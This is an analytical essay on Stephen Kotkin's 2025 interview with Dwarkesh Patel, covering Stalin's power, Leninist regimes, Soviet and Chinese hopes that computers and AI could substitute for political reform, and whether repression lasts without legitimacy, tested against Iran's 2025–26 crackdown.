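# Stephen Kotkin's interview with Dwarkesh Patel on power, authoritarian states and technology

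## The interview, its questions about AI and its reception

On 10 July 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Stephen Kotkin, an American historian of Russia, under the title *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*. The Dwarkesh Podcast lists its length as 2 hours and 12 minutes. Most of it concerns Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, and the regime that Vladimir Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, set up after seizing power in Russia in 1917. Kotkin also discussed technology. He thinks dictatorships need it to keep up with rival powers and hope it will spare them political reform, but he doubts that it can keep them in power for good. The interview hardly mentions artificial intelligence by name, but his view is relevant to the worry that AI could let a dictatorship last indefinitely.

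Kotkin taught at Princeton for 33 years and then moved full time to the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre at Stanford University, which dated his appointment from September 2022. He had lived in the Soviet steel city of Magnitogorsk in the 1980s and used its archives to write his first well-known book, *Magnetic Mountain*. His largest work is a biography of Stalin, planned in three volumes. *Paradoxes of Power* (2014) goes up to 1928 and *Waiting for Hitler* (2017) up to 1941. In November 2024 Kotkin told the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography*, that he was about halfway through the third, *Totalitarian Superpower*, and still several years from publication. A later listing gave its publication date as July 2026, but in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalinism as (Mostly) Politics & (Lessly) Psychopathology* the economist Brad DeLong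 (2025) thought the book would probably miss that date. Kotkin's profile at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, where he holds a second post, lists only the first two volumes as published.

Patel began his podcast in 2020 as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. He interviews historians and economists, but he is known largely for his conversations about AI with researchers such as Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever and with the heads of Meta and Microsoft. *The Economist* called him "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dwarkesh Patel*. AI remains central to the show, and in November 2026 the podcast feed on moon.fm included a 44-minute essay by Patel on AI development.

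Patel divided the published interview into seven parts.

| Start | Length | Subject | Times AI comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | 24 min | How repressive the tsars were, why states modernize, and whether reformers should have backed the tsar as the lesser evil | 3 |
| 0:23:45 | 14 min | How peasants seizing land helped Lenin into power, and how Stalin took the land back | 1 |
| 0:37:38 | 25 min | Why so many people carried out the famine and the Great Terror, Stalin's mass arrests and executions of 1936–38 | 0 |
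| 1:02:26 | 11 min | The split on the left between those who would abolish capitalism and those who would manage it | 0 |
| 1:13:01 | 22 min | How much credit the Chinese Communist Party deserves for China's growth | 0 |
| 1:35:13 | 18 min | Why nobody killed Stalin | 0 |
| 1:52:45 | 19 min | Soviet and Chinese hopes that technology could make up for the faults of communism | 1 |

An authoritarian regime is a government whose ruler faces weak or almost no institutional limits. A Leninist system is an authoritarian regime in which one party rules, permits no rival party and places its own members in control of the state. Kotkin prefers "Leninist" to "Marxist-Leninist" for today's China. Observers disagree about how many Chinese officials still believe in Marxism, but nobody disputes the party's monopoly on power.

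Kotkin argued that China's Communists let markets back in after Mao Zedong died in 1976 because they lacked state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. Mao's Cultural Revolution had sent economic planners to do manual labour in villages, so the party could no longer reimpose central planning and grudgingly let people trade. North Korea had famines too, but it never wrecked its administration in this way, and it kept its controls. Patel doubted that incapacity explained so much, since China's special economic zones took deliberate effort and Deng Xiaoping, Mao's eventual successor, had to push the party into further opening. Kotkin granted that policy played a part but thought it mostly followed what ordinary Chinese were already doing.

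Political legitimacy is the belief among the people and officials that a regime has the right to rule. Kotkin treats it as separate from wealth and force. He said, for example, that Russia and China could supply Iran's government with missiles but never with legitimacy.

### Where AI comes up

AI comes up by name five times in the conversation, first in Kotkin's opening answer, where he listed things a modern power must have. He said regimes like those in Beijing and Tehran want tanks, airplanes and AI without the property rights and separated powers that might come with them. He included AI as the up-to-date item on the list and did not say how it differs from a tank.

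Patel brought up AI next. Kotkin argues in his first volume that countries modernize because stronger rivals would otherwise dominate them, and Patel wondered whether this still holds. He said it would be unthinkable for Germany to take over France if French AI turned out worse than German AI. In the third mention of AI, Kotkin replied that France could lose to a rival in AI and keep its political system, whereas an autocracy has to worry about such defeats every day.

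The fourth mention of AI is in an aside about the tsar's secret police. Kotkin describes them as a small force of near-intellectuals who followed revolutionaries around and opened their mail. They also read Lenin's tracts and wrote summaries of them, with notes on how to rebut the ideas, "like AI would do now". AI does not come up again for nearly an hour and a half.

AI comes up again about ten minutes before the end. Patel had suggested that harsh crackdowns seem, historically, to work. Kotkin answered that the repressive apparatus (the police, soldiers, informers and officials who enforce a regime's rule) is made up of people, not machines or AI. This is the only mention of AI that Kotkin's argument depends on, since people can refuse an order. A listener who follows AI would most want a follow-up question here about what happens if machines take over some of that work, but Patel didn't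 ask one. Kotkin spoke for almost nine minutes, and Patel then said it was a good note to close on.

In the interview, Kotkin and Patel do not discuss how governments should regulate AI systems, humans losing control of them, or AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the goals or values its makers intend.

### The notes Patel published beforehand

Patel had more questions about AI than he got to ask. The day after the recording, before the episode came out, he released his preparatory notes as *On Kotkin's 2 volumes on Stalin*. They contain a summary of the two books, his reactions and about forty questions. He explained that he could never cover more than a small part of what interested him in one conversation.

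Patel's main question about AI starts from Kotkin's account of modernization. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in steel and chemicals and Britain controlled the seas. China, long the foremost power in the world, could not keep British opium out of its own markets. Russia's rulers saw what happened to countries that fell behind, and they hurried to industrialize. Patel asked whether such pressure makes countries adopt new technology faster than domestic opposition would suggest. If so, he suggested, people may overrate the regulatory and political barriers to adopting AI, and America may feel compelled to race China on AI as Russia once felt compelled to race Germany on industry.

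Patel never put this suggestion to Kotkin, which is a pity, because the Russian case doesn't clearly support it. By Patel's own summary, the tsarist government had two capable reformers, Sergei Witte and Pyotr Stolypin, and median incomes rose by half in the twenty years before the revolution. But the reforms failed because of domestic politics. Aristocrats saw them as a threat to their interests, while liberals thought they were too little, too late and came from an illegitimate government. Foreign pressure started the reforms but couldn't overcome this opposition. Someone who expects American politics to slow AI down could cite the same history.

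Patel himself saw a further difficulty. In the next question in his notes, he asked whether the pressure to modernize survives now that wars of conquest have become rarer. No European country, he wrote, could blunder so badly today that a neighbour would carve up its territory. If that is right, a race with China would need some motive other than the fear that drove Russia. Patel did ask this second question in the interview. He had not mentioned AI in the version in his notes, and by the time of the recording he had added the example of France and Germany. Kotkin's answer dealt with France and with autocracies. He did not say which pattern the United States would follow in a contest with China, so the interview does not answer Patel's unasked question about the race.

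In the notes, Patel also compares the other Bolshevik leaders' failure to remove Stalin with the brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. After Lenin died in 1924, the Bolshevik leaders had a document, attributed to him, that called for Stalin's removal as the party's general secretary. Lev Kamenev read it to a small closed session but kept it from the full congress of 1,300. Nikolai Bukharin, who edited the party newspaper, *Pravda*, never printed it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week. Patel recalled that the board had said only that Altman had not been consistently candid. He concluded that half measures against a leader fail.

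The comparison between OpenAI and the Bolsheviks is fair enough on secrecy, since in both cases people with a case against a leader kept most of it from the audience whose support they needed. It fits less well otherwise. OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss Altman, whereas Stalin's colleagues rejected his offers to resign. Patel's notes include a question about what would have happened if they had accepted. In the interview, he left out OpenAI and asked only about the Bolsheviks. He asked why men who knew they were doomed, and who still held high office, did not denounce Stalin at a party meeting, and what a second Stalin in the ruling Politburo in 1934 would have done to save himself.

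Patel's notes included several other questions about technology that he didn't ask. One was whether the rapid technical change of the early twentieth century, with its cars, aircraft and radio, was connected to the period's political extremism. Another was whether central planning, in which the state sets output and allocates supplies, had been somewhat workable then because industry needed huge investment but little information about what consumers wanted. He also didn't ask the modern version of that question, which is whether better computing could supply the missing information.

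The last big question of the interview comes close to the subject of AI. Patel recalled that Eastern Europe's communist governments, with productivity falling, had borrowed money and invested it in search of a "technological miracle". He asked how far China today resembles them, adding that Eastern Europe had struggled to export while many people think China exports too much. His wording closely follows his notes, and AI appears in neither. Kotkin's answer was about "computers" and "tech". He said that China's leaders might hope to use such technology to raise productivity, and to make their rule immune from challenge through total surveillance and the ability to spot trouble before it happens.

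This probably applies to AI, since AI systems do the work of predicting trouble from surveillance data. An exchange from eight months earlier supports that reading. Cowen had asked Kotkin why the Soviets of the 1960s were so obsessed with "cybernetics and AI", cybernetics being the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations. Kotkin replied that it had promised to make planning work better without the party giving up any power, and that the Chinese party has the same fantasy now. But in that conversation too, the word "AI" came from the interviewer. Kotkin has a general argument about technology and dictatorship, which he did not explicitly apply to present-day AI in either conversation.

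### Reception

Judging by the few surviving traces, people picked up on the interview's discussion of Marxism. Dwarkesh Clips, the podcast's channel for short excerpts, released a video on why intellectuals find Marxism so attractive. On 25 August 2025, the user C C (2025) shared it on the discussion forum SciVillage with a partial transcript and the titles of two related videos, one on the left's hundred-year civil war with itself and one arguing that Stalin was not the problem. The user's own theory was that scholars in the humanities, losing ground to science in the twentieth century, took up ethics and the fight against oppression as subjects outside the scope of science, and that Marxism provided a ready-made programme.

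Two readers left comments under Patel's notes. One recommended *Main Currents of Marxism*, the history by the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, and argued that Bukharin confessed to invented crimes because he believed confessing was a last service to the party. The other thought Russia went left and Germany right because Russia's intellectuals had united against the tsar while Germany's stayed divided. These responses are far too few to show what the wider audience made of the interview, and none addressed the remarks about AI.

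## Why autocrats need new technology and fear what comes with it

Kotkin argues that rivalry between states drives modernization, by which he means acquiring the industry, weapons and skills needed to compete with other powers. He denies that it happens by itself as societies develop. If one country has steel ships, he told Patel, the others either build their own or wait for foreigners to arrive in theirs and take charge, as the Americans did in Japan.

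### The engineer dilemma

A modern navy needs steel and chemicals, and those industries need factory workers and engineers. The tsars did not want the workers to strike or the engineers who designed their guns to have views on autocracy. But the schooling that produced engineers also produced people who read and argued about politics. The regime therefore repressed the people it needed "like oxygen", as Kotkin put it.

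Stalin's education is an example. He went to a seminary, which Kotkin said was the highest schooling available in the Caucasus. The government needed graduates but was too frightened of student politics to allow a university there. Stalin, a star pupil, read banned books at the seminary anyway and left for the revolutionary underground.

The tsars' biggest reforms followed military defeats, which is good evidence for the part of the argument about rivalry. Losing the Crimean War led to the freeing of the serfs in the 1860s. Losing to Japan, together with strikes and peasant revolts, led to a parliament of sorts in 1905, which the tsar regretted almost at once. The part about engineers is weaker, because in Kotkin's own account of 1917, peasants who wanted land mattered more than educated people with opinions, and the peasants would have wanted land even if Russia had not built steelworks.

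Kotkin thinks the rulers of Iran, Russia, China and North Korea face the same dilemma today. Patel pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea industrialized under authoritarian governments and then became democracies. Kotkin called them rare exceptions. They would hardly reassure a dictator, though, since industry outlasted authoritarian rule in both places.

China's experience with the internet is a better counterexample, because the Communist Party imported the technology that seemed most likely to bring dangerous ideas with it and still stayed in power. In *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, Arthur Kroeber, a founding partner of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told Patel that in the late 1990s people expected the internet to bring down authoritarian governments. China's leaders bet that it would speed up development and also strengthen their control, and Kroeber thinks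 they were right on both counts.

### Does falling behind still threaten anyone?

Kotkin didn't dispute Patel's point that Germany would not take over a France with worse AI, but he saw a danger to the regime itself rather than to its borders. In France, he said, students might march and the government might fall, but nobody would call the Republic illegitimate. For an autocracy, by contrast, he said competing is "existential for you every day".

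This is a different argument from the one about steel ships, and Kotkin offered less support for it. In his answer, he named no autocracy that fell in peacetime because a rival had better technology. The argument also fits poorly with his later claim in the interview that communism can fail at everything, even at feeding people, and survive so long as it suppresses political alternatives. North Korea has lagged behind South Korea for decades without collapsing. In *Kotkin on China*, a 2023 conversation with Schneider, he had used the word "existential" for a different danger, that the Chinese party might open up too far and unravel.

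The two claims can both be true if falling behind is dangerous mainly when it leads to defeat in war, or when people can see a more successful alternative nearby. Kotkin thinks Hong Kong was such an alternative, with real elections on what had become Chinese territory, and that Xi Jinping shut it down for that reason. In that case, a country's AI ranking would matter much less than how its people and soldiers viewed it.

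The Soviet Union did fall far behind in technology, but Kotkin blames its collapse on political reform.

### Why a Leninist party cannot half reform

Kotkin says a Leninist party cannot be half communist, just as a woman cannot be half pregnant. If its leaders allow debate inside the party while keeping other parties illegal, somebody eventually asks for a different party. The leaders must then either crack down or let the debate continue until they lose their monopoly on power. His examples are Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. He told Schneider that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, watching events in Prague, said at a Politburo meeting that "reform is counterrevolution".

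Gorbachev believed in a gentler communism and let the political opening continue. Formally, the Soviet Union was a federation of equal republics, and only the party, with its military discipline, held it together from the centre. When the party collapsed, the republics left.

Three cases are not many, and Soviet troops cut two of them short, so nobody knows where Hungary and Czechoslovakia would have ended up. It matters more for China that its leaders believe something similar. In remarks from 2013 that Schneider read out, Xi blamed the Soviet collapse on a party that had repudiated Lenin, Stalin and its own past. By then Xi had spent years running the Central Party School, where, Kotkin says, officials study the Soviet collapse more than any other subject. Kotkin suspects that without Gorbachev's example the Chinese party might have tried political reform itself.

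A communist party can reform the economy only up to a point, because private wealth gives people power that the party didn't grant them. Leaders free the economy when they need growth and restrict it when businesspeople start to look like rivals. Lenin allowed private markets in 1921, when the country was starving, and Stalin abolished them once it had recovered. Kotkin sees Deng Xiaoping's reforms as a version of Lenin's, and says he spent years wondering when the Chinese party would crack down on the private sector again.

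Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, tried to control the new millionaires by making them party members. Kotkin says the millionaires corrupted the party instead, and that officials went into business by seizing other people's property. Xi did the reverse, pushing party officials into private companies as directors and chief executives. He also made examples of owners who wouldn't cooperate, some of them in technology.

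Kroeber describes the same swing between growth and control but attributes more motives to China's leaders. In November 2020 they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Financial, the finance arm of the online retailer Alibaba. Kroeber says they thought its plans would bring China the kind of financial system that America had in 2005, shortly before the crash. They then told internet companies to stay out of various businesses in finance, telehealth and social media. They acted partly out of fear for the party's power and partly out of fear of a financial crisis, which democracies also regulate to prevent.

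### Who made China rich

Kotkin and Patel disagreed most over why China's Communist Party allowed markets. Kotkin argued that the Cultural Revolution had left the party unable to plan the economy. He cited the grudging decrees of the time, which he caricatured as letting people sell onions but not potatoes, then potatoes but only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Patel argued that the party chose to allow markets, recalling that Deng threatened to remove Jiang when he tried to slow the opening after the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

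Patel also asked why Stalin's purges and the Second World War hadn't wrecked Soviet planning in the same way. Kotkin replied that Deng never dismantled the political system, which is true but doesn't explain why the damaged Soviet bureaucracy could still plan an economy and the damaged Chinese one couldn't.

Patel observed that every capitalist country has officials who would like to ban potatoes, and that people still credit its government for holding back. Kotkin conceded that this was fair. He said people exaggerate the effects of policy in every country, and that the United States has produced about a quarter of the world's output since 1880 under all kinds of taxes and tariffs.

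Kotkin's largest concession was his list of what the party did deserve credit for. Deng saw that Japan had grown rich by selling to American consumers, and he moved China away from the Soviet Union and towards the United States, which granted it normal trading terms in 1980. Money and technology from Japan and Taiwan came in through Hong Kong, where ordinary investors working under British law, not party officials, decided who got capital. Kotkin said that Deng did this on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with his own earlier claim that society, not the party, created the economic miracle.

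Kroeber's view falls somewhere between theirs. He sees "a lot of groping" rather than a master plan, but he credits the leaders with getting a few large things right. They invited the world's leading companies in to learn from them, channelled huge household savings into investment, and told local officials that their job was to raise output. Much of the money was wasted, but Kroeber thinks a more careful system would have lent less and grown more slowly.

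In *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave Patel what he called most economists' understanding of China's growth. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, local governments raised and spent much of their own revenue, so they had good reason to court investors and offer tax breaks. This led to growth driven mainly by private firms. In 1994 Beijing took over the most lucrative tax, and local independence has mostly shrunk since.

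Shih's account supports Kotkin in that the central government had loose control and private business did most of the work. But local governments that compete for foreign factories are using state capacity, so the state doesn't look helpless. Patel seems right that officials acted deliberately, and Kotkin seems right that nobody designed the outcome. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Kotkin (2026) again credited the boom mainly to the Chinese people's diligence and ingenuity and called party officials parasites on it.

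The dispute matters for technology. If the party's main contribution was to stop interfering, China should lose much of its inventiveness under Xi's return to control. But officials may be able to do something similar with AI if they helped to build the boom.

### Computers instead of reform

In Kotkin's view, the Soviet leaders had run out of other ideas by the 1970s. They had tried market incentives in 1965 without success, and after the Prague Spring they thought political reform was suicidal. So they turned to what he calls "technological fantasies", above all the hope that computers could fix the planned economy while the party kept its monopoly on power.

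On 1 October 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo to pay for a national computer network. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still set output by plan and not by market prices, but computer models would speed up the planning. The government had already begun installing management computers in 1966. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor, put the budget at one billion roubles for the first five years, rising to a projected 11 billion for 1981–85. Soviet analysts eventually calculated that the full network would need nearly 25,000 computer centres.

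By the end of 1985 the country had about 44,000 industrial enterprises but had installed only 3,672 of the systems meant for managing them. Most of the systems did little more than bookkeeping. The computers were slow and unreliable, and the data had to travel over a poor telephone network.

The managers were a harder problem. A Soviet factory manager had to meet production targets, and installing a computer disrupted production. A working computer also made it harder for him to falsify the figures he reported to his superiors. At the top, the state planning agency and the statistical office fought over who would run the network. Better machines would have solved the technical problems but wouldn't have given managers a reason to enter honest numbers. The leaders would have had to change how they rewarded and punished managers, which was the sort of reform the computers were supposed to make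 unnecessary.

State involvement alone does not explain why the Soviet networks failed. Peters points out in *How Not to Network a Nation*, a history of those networks, that ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, grew out of well-managed government subsidies.

East Germany put its hopes in microchips. In 1977 a report warned the ruling party's Central Committee that the country was up to nine years behind the world leaders in microelectronics. The state turned to industrial espionage and spent billions on research, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014). In September 1988 engineers presented the party leader, Erich Honecker, with a one-megabit memory chip. Each chip would have cost about a hundred times as much as its Western equivalent, which Toshiba had been mass-producing for two years.

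The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, supplied stolen Western machines for engineers to copy. According to Stokes's *Constructing Socialism*, a history of East German technology, the ministry ordered the computer maker Robotron in 1985 to copy an American computer exactly. The engineers objected that the design would be ten years old by the time they could produce it. They managed to copy it, but the country could hardly sell the copy in the West without retaliation. Stokes argues that the steady supply of stolen models made industry lazy about its own research. Copying was also becoming harder, because engineers couldn't learn how to manufacture a chip by looking at a finished one.

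Historians disagree about how much harm the chip programme did. Stokes reports that Raymond Bentley thinks it deprived the rest of industry of investment, while W. R. Lee and Nigel Swain treat the bloc's weak computer industry as a symptom of an economy that already couldn't innovate. Kotkin's argument depends only on the second view. Honecker was still confident in 1989. During the protests that soon helped bring down his regime, he admired a prototype processor and declared that neither ox nor ass could stop socialism, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How East Germany lost the battle for technology*.

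### China's AI programme

Kotkin admits that the earlier failures are few and don't prove that China will fail too. China is in a much better position in several ways. East Germany knew it was years behind, whereas in late 2026 the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek, the first company to draw wide attention abroad to Chinese AI, grew out of a hedge fund, not a state programme. Kroeber had seen reports that its success caused some unease in Beijing, where officials wondered why it hadn't come out of the official plan.

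Chinese AI companies also compete with one another. Patel suggested that the government might force them to pool their scarce advanced chips in a single project. Kroeber was confident that it couldn't, because Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba have their own money and allies in government. Patel took this as a reason to lower his estimate of China's chances, since training large models benefits from concentrating chips. But the companies' independence means that China is not repeating the Soviet mistake of handing a whole technology to quarrelling ministries.

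The resemblance is closer in what the leaders hope technology will do for them. Kroeber accuses them of "technological fetishism", which he thinks they share with Silicon Valley. Under Xi they have put technology targets ahead of growth, expecting chips, robots and green energy to raise everyone's income. They have also restricted the service industries where most new jobs would come from, and weak demand has pushed prices down. Kroeber sees few links between the high-tech industries and the other 90 per cent or so of the economy. This fits Kotkin's idea of technology as a substitute for reform quite well, although the reforms Kroeber has in mind are economic and wouldn't threaten the party's monopoly on power.

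China also still depends on foreign technology. In his 2026 essay, Kotkin argued that authoritarian regimes usually need mass transfers from the advanced democracies, and said that Apple alone pledged $275 billion of investment in China in 2016. The United States is trying to use that dependence by controlling chip exports.

Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, gives a more favourable history, tracing China's AI programme back to Deng's decision to make science the driver of development and crediting an unusually capable bureaucracy with much of what followed. He also uses China to test the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that countries become rich only if a strong society balances a strong state. Bequelin finds almost no such counterweight in China, yet its economy grew about a hundredfold in four decades. That growth challenges both Kotkin's argument and the theory's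 prediction that unchecked states smother innovation.

The party may still stifle its AI companies. Shih pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science, who said China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can shut down its AI on the party's behalf. He has no direct knowledge of DeepSeek, but infers this because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do so. He also expects the party to require people to check whatever AI produces, which would slow companies down.

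Kroeber predicted that the leaders would treat AI as they had treated the internet, promoting it first and working out how to control it as they went. Adoption so far supports his prediction. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) quotes an article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who wrote that the country had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026. Chen also listed AI as a threat to political and ideological security, which supports Shih's point about the leaders' fear.

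Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage in controlling the most advanced AI. Despite his title, he is not writing about who can build it. In the West, he says, scientists, companies and politicians talk over one another, and no institution has the authority to impose limits. He argues that in China the party has that authority and will use it against any machine that threatens its rule.

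He is probably right about the difference in authority, but control requires more than authority. Engineers ordered to keep an AI system loyal to the party still need a way to do it, and Chen's list of dangers doesn't include one. Kroeber thinks open societies have the edge in building and using AI. He expects most of the economic benefit to come from applications, and Western companies can try theirs out in most of the world, while Chinese developers work inside what he calls a walled garden. Patel's case for China was that it adds roughly as much generating capacity each year as France or Britain has in total, and data centres need a great deal of electricity.

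According to Shih, the party wants to place people in companies and government offices who will stop an AI system when they have to. Its ability to stop a system therefore depends on those people following orders.

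## Why dictators depend on people who can refuse orders

At the end of the 1920s Stalin began collectivization, the forced transfer of peasant land into state-controlled farms. Peasants had seized that land in 1917 and 1918 and treated it as their own, though they never legally owned it. Patel asked Kotkin why taking it from about 100 million people didn't bring down the regime, since Stalin treated the peasants far worse than the tsar had.

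### How Stalin got people to carry out his orders

Kotkin says the tsar had only a small secret police force and relied mainly on the army to put down unrest. Stalin needed a much larger force to take farms across eleven time zones, but he didn't have one when he started. In Kotkin's account, the secret police grew as they forced the peasants into collective farms, and by the end Stalin had an organization he could turn on anyone.

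The size of the force doesn't explain why its members did the work. Patel brought up the "twenty-five-thousanders", recruits whom Stalin sent to take grain from families who would clearly starve without it. Kotkin pointed him to Lev Kopelev, who wrote the memoir *The Education of a True Believer*. Kopelev took part as a young man, even in his native village, and later became a dissident.

Kotkin says such people blamed capitalism for the First World War and its millions of dead. They thought that abolishing capitalism would end war and poverty, and that a young activist with a red star on his cap could help. They were also sure that the cause had enemies who pretended to be loyal. They thought the police could not catch the guilty without arresting some innocent people.

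Patel found this hard to believe of interrogators who tortured prisoners into confessing to invented crimes. Kotkin replied that belief, doubt and cynicism coexist in almost everybody. That is plausible, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because any amount of cynicism is consistent with it. He relies on the once-secret archives for evidence. He said their main lesson is that "the Nazis were Nazis and the communists were communists".

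People who didn't believe in communism had no rival group to join, because the party had suppressed them all. An official who hated collectivization could choose only between communism and a return to tsarism.

During the Great Terror, Stalin had secret policemen killed while they were still killing others for him, and the police kept working. Kotkin finds it astonishing that a state could murder so many of its own officers, officials and policemen without collapsing. Hitler, by comparison, gave pensions to the generals he disliked. Kotkin again points to belief in communism as the explanation. But the policemen's obedience to a ruler who might well kill them is hard to reconcile with Kotkin's later claim that repression fails when those who carry it out turn against it.

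### Why nobody removed Stalin

Between 1923 and 1928 Stalin offered to resign six times, three times in writing and three times aloud. Kotkin says Stalin's colleagues begged him to stay each time, and within ten years he had killed nearly all of them.

In Kotkin's view, the other Soviet leaders could not have known that Stalin would become a mass murderer, because ruling the country made him one. They also wanted to end private farming, but they thought it couldn't be done. When Stalin did it anyway, most of them were grateful and came to think the revolution might not survive without him.

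By the time Soviet officials could see the danger, they faced a collective action problem: they would all gain by acting together, but whoever acted first took a terrible risk. Kotkin asked Patel to imagine that the two of them were Soviet officials. In this scenario, Kotkin says that Stalin is wrecking the country and they must get rid of him. Patel agrees, but he can't be sure that Stalin didn't send Kotkin to test him. The secret police listen to Patel's telephone, and his driver and maid report to them. The safest thing Patel can do is report Kotkin at once, which protects Stalin even though both men want him gone.

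This doesn't explain why no lone assassin tried to kill Stalin. Revolutionaries had killed tsarist ministers, and Hitler escaped a bomb that a German worker planted in a Munich hall only because he left early. Kotkin knows of no serious attempt on Stalin, though Patel recalled from Kotkin's book that in 1928 Stalin went to his country house with a single bodyguard. Kotkin noted that Stalin avoided public appearances but admitted that the lack of attempts remains "mysterious".

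Kotkin asked the same question about today's rulers. He said Vladimir Putin is ruining Russia, yet the officials around him haven't removed him, even though some of them have fallen out of windows. He estimated that Xi has driven favourable opinion of China abroad down from roughly 75 to 25 per cent, and said the people around Xi let it happen. Kotkin thinks elites rarely act in such cases because they don't trust one another.

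The professionals who keep a dictator in power are also the people best placed to overthrow him, so dictators try to keep them divided. In his 2026 essay, Kotkin describes how rulers give security agencies overlapping duties, so that each fears the others. They also keep their own bodyguards separate from the main security services, as Stalin did and Putin does.

### Legitimacy and the political bank run

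Kotkin used this dependence on other people to answer Patel's last big question, about China and technology. He accepted that technology might give China's leaders the output and surveillance they hope for, and might even win the party another thirty or forty years of support, as economic growth had done. But if growth stops, the party loses its reason for being in power. Kotkin thinks lasting legitimacy comes from citizens who have real freedoms and can vote out leaders they dislike.

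A dictator without legitimacy can still use force, but he can't arrest and shoot people himself. He signs a decree, which passes down the chain of command to an officer in the street. Anyone in the chain can refuse. Kotkin calls this political defection, and thinks it happens when people no longer believe in what they would be killing or dying for.

Kotkin compares what follows to a bank run. A bank with stone columns looks solid until customers suspect that it can't pay them. Then they all rush to take their money out, and the bank fails. The comparison fits an army well, because a soldier who refuses alone may be shot but is much safer if his whole regiment refuses with him. Soldiers may therefore obey for years after they lose faith in the regime, then refuse together within days.

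Kotkin's example is Petrograd, as St Petersburg was called during the war, in early 1917. Workers, many of them women, went on strike and marched for bread. The secret police were too few to stop them, so the government called out elite army units and ordered them to shoot. The army decided not to. The soldiers were peasants, and the workers had been peasants until recently. Some workers still went home at harvest time to the villages the soldiers came from.

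Kotkin leaves out that some of the soldiers did fire on the crowds before their regiment mutinied the next morning. This helps his argument in one way, since it shows how suddenly obedience can end. It also means that nobody can judge an army's loyalty by whether it fired on a crowd the day before.

### Do crackdowns simply work?

Patel doubted that legitimacy mattered so much. He said that when authoritarians crack down really hard, "it kind of just works". The tsar had economic growth of about 2 per cent until 1917 and fell, while Stalin relied on repression and died in office.

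Kotkin's first response was that Stalin and his police are dead "and their system is gone". That is true, but the system outlived Stalin by 38 years. Kotkin then agreed that repression works until the people doing it decide to stop. This is nearly true by definition, because a government that falls to unarmed crowds must have had forces that failed to stop them. The claim would be useful only if we could use it to predict when those forces will refuse, which Kotkin said is very hard. He gave one detailed example of refusal but no count of how often soldiers refuse or obey.

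Kotkin's claim that communism survives as long as it suppresses political alternatives also seems to conflict with his calling legitimacy "ultimately decisive". Both can be true if suppression keeps such regimes in power for a long time and their illegitimacy eventually brings them down. But then Kotkin isn't predicting when they will fall, so China's Communists could rule for another century without proving him wrong. He made a similar claim about technology, which he said might work for them but would not be "permanent even if it does work".

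By Kotkin's own account, democracy isn't permanent either. He told Patel that constitutional governments failed in Mexico, Iran, China, Russia and Portugal early in the twentieth century, and that France went through several republics. Most of those systems were new or fragile. Established democracies may well last longer than dictatorships, but Kotkin was talking about permanence rather than the odds of survival.

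### Iran since July 2025

Kotkin was more definite about Iran, which he said was "on the precipice". He guessed that about 20 per cent of Iranians supported the regime and that a majority despised it. Since then the country has had an enormous uprising and a war that killed its supreme leader, which together are a strong test of his view.

The uprising began on 28 December 2025, when Tehran merchants closed their shops over inflation and the falling currency. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), it spread to about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and became the largest wave of protest since the 1979 revolution. Protesters soon demanded an end to clerical rule. On 8 January, the day the protests peaked, the authorities cut off the internet and telephones.

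The security forces fired. Amnesty International gathered videos and witness accounts of men shooting from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and torsos. The shooters belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic system, to its Basij militia and to the police. Amnesty says they carried out massacres, mainly on 8 and 9 January.

The blackout makes the number of dead uncertain. An Iranian official told Reuters that about 2,000 people had died. By 28 January the human rights news agency HRANA had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating another 17,091. Other estimates from mid-January ranged from 12,000 to 20,000. Two American research groups that track unrest recorded 116 protests in their update of 9 January, 22 on 11 January and none on 14 January. They probably missed some protests, but the UK government also concluded that the crackdown had succeeded.

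Journalists and analysts looked for the defections that Kotkin's theory requires and didn't find them. On 10 January H. A. Hellyer of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told CNN that there had been no serious defections among the elite or the security forces, as reported in RUSI's *Iran’s troubled regime cracks down hard as Trump ratchets up pressure* (2026). Nakhoul (2026) found no signs of fracture in the security elite in her Reuters report, *Why Iran's clerical establishment still holds as protests rage*. Vali Nasr, an Iranian-American scholar, told her that protesters could win only if crowds stayed in the streets much longer and part of the security forces defected. Nasr was using much the same theory as Kotkin, and in January it correctly predicted that the regime would hold.

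Iran's regular army might have defected. A RUSI analyst wrote for The Insider that it has never been as loyal as the Guards. The tsar had to rely on an army like that in Petrograd, while Iran's rulers had the Guards and the Basij, who together number close to a million. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. If Kotkin is right that a fifth of Iranians support the regime, it has about 18 million supporters, many times more than it needs to fill those forces, so a government can find enough believers to shoot its opponents even when most of its people consider it illegitimate.

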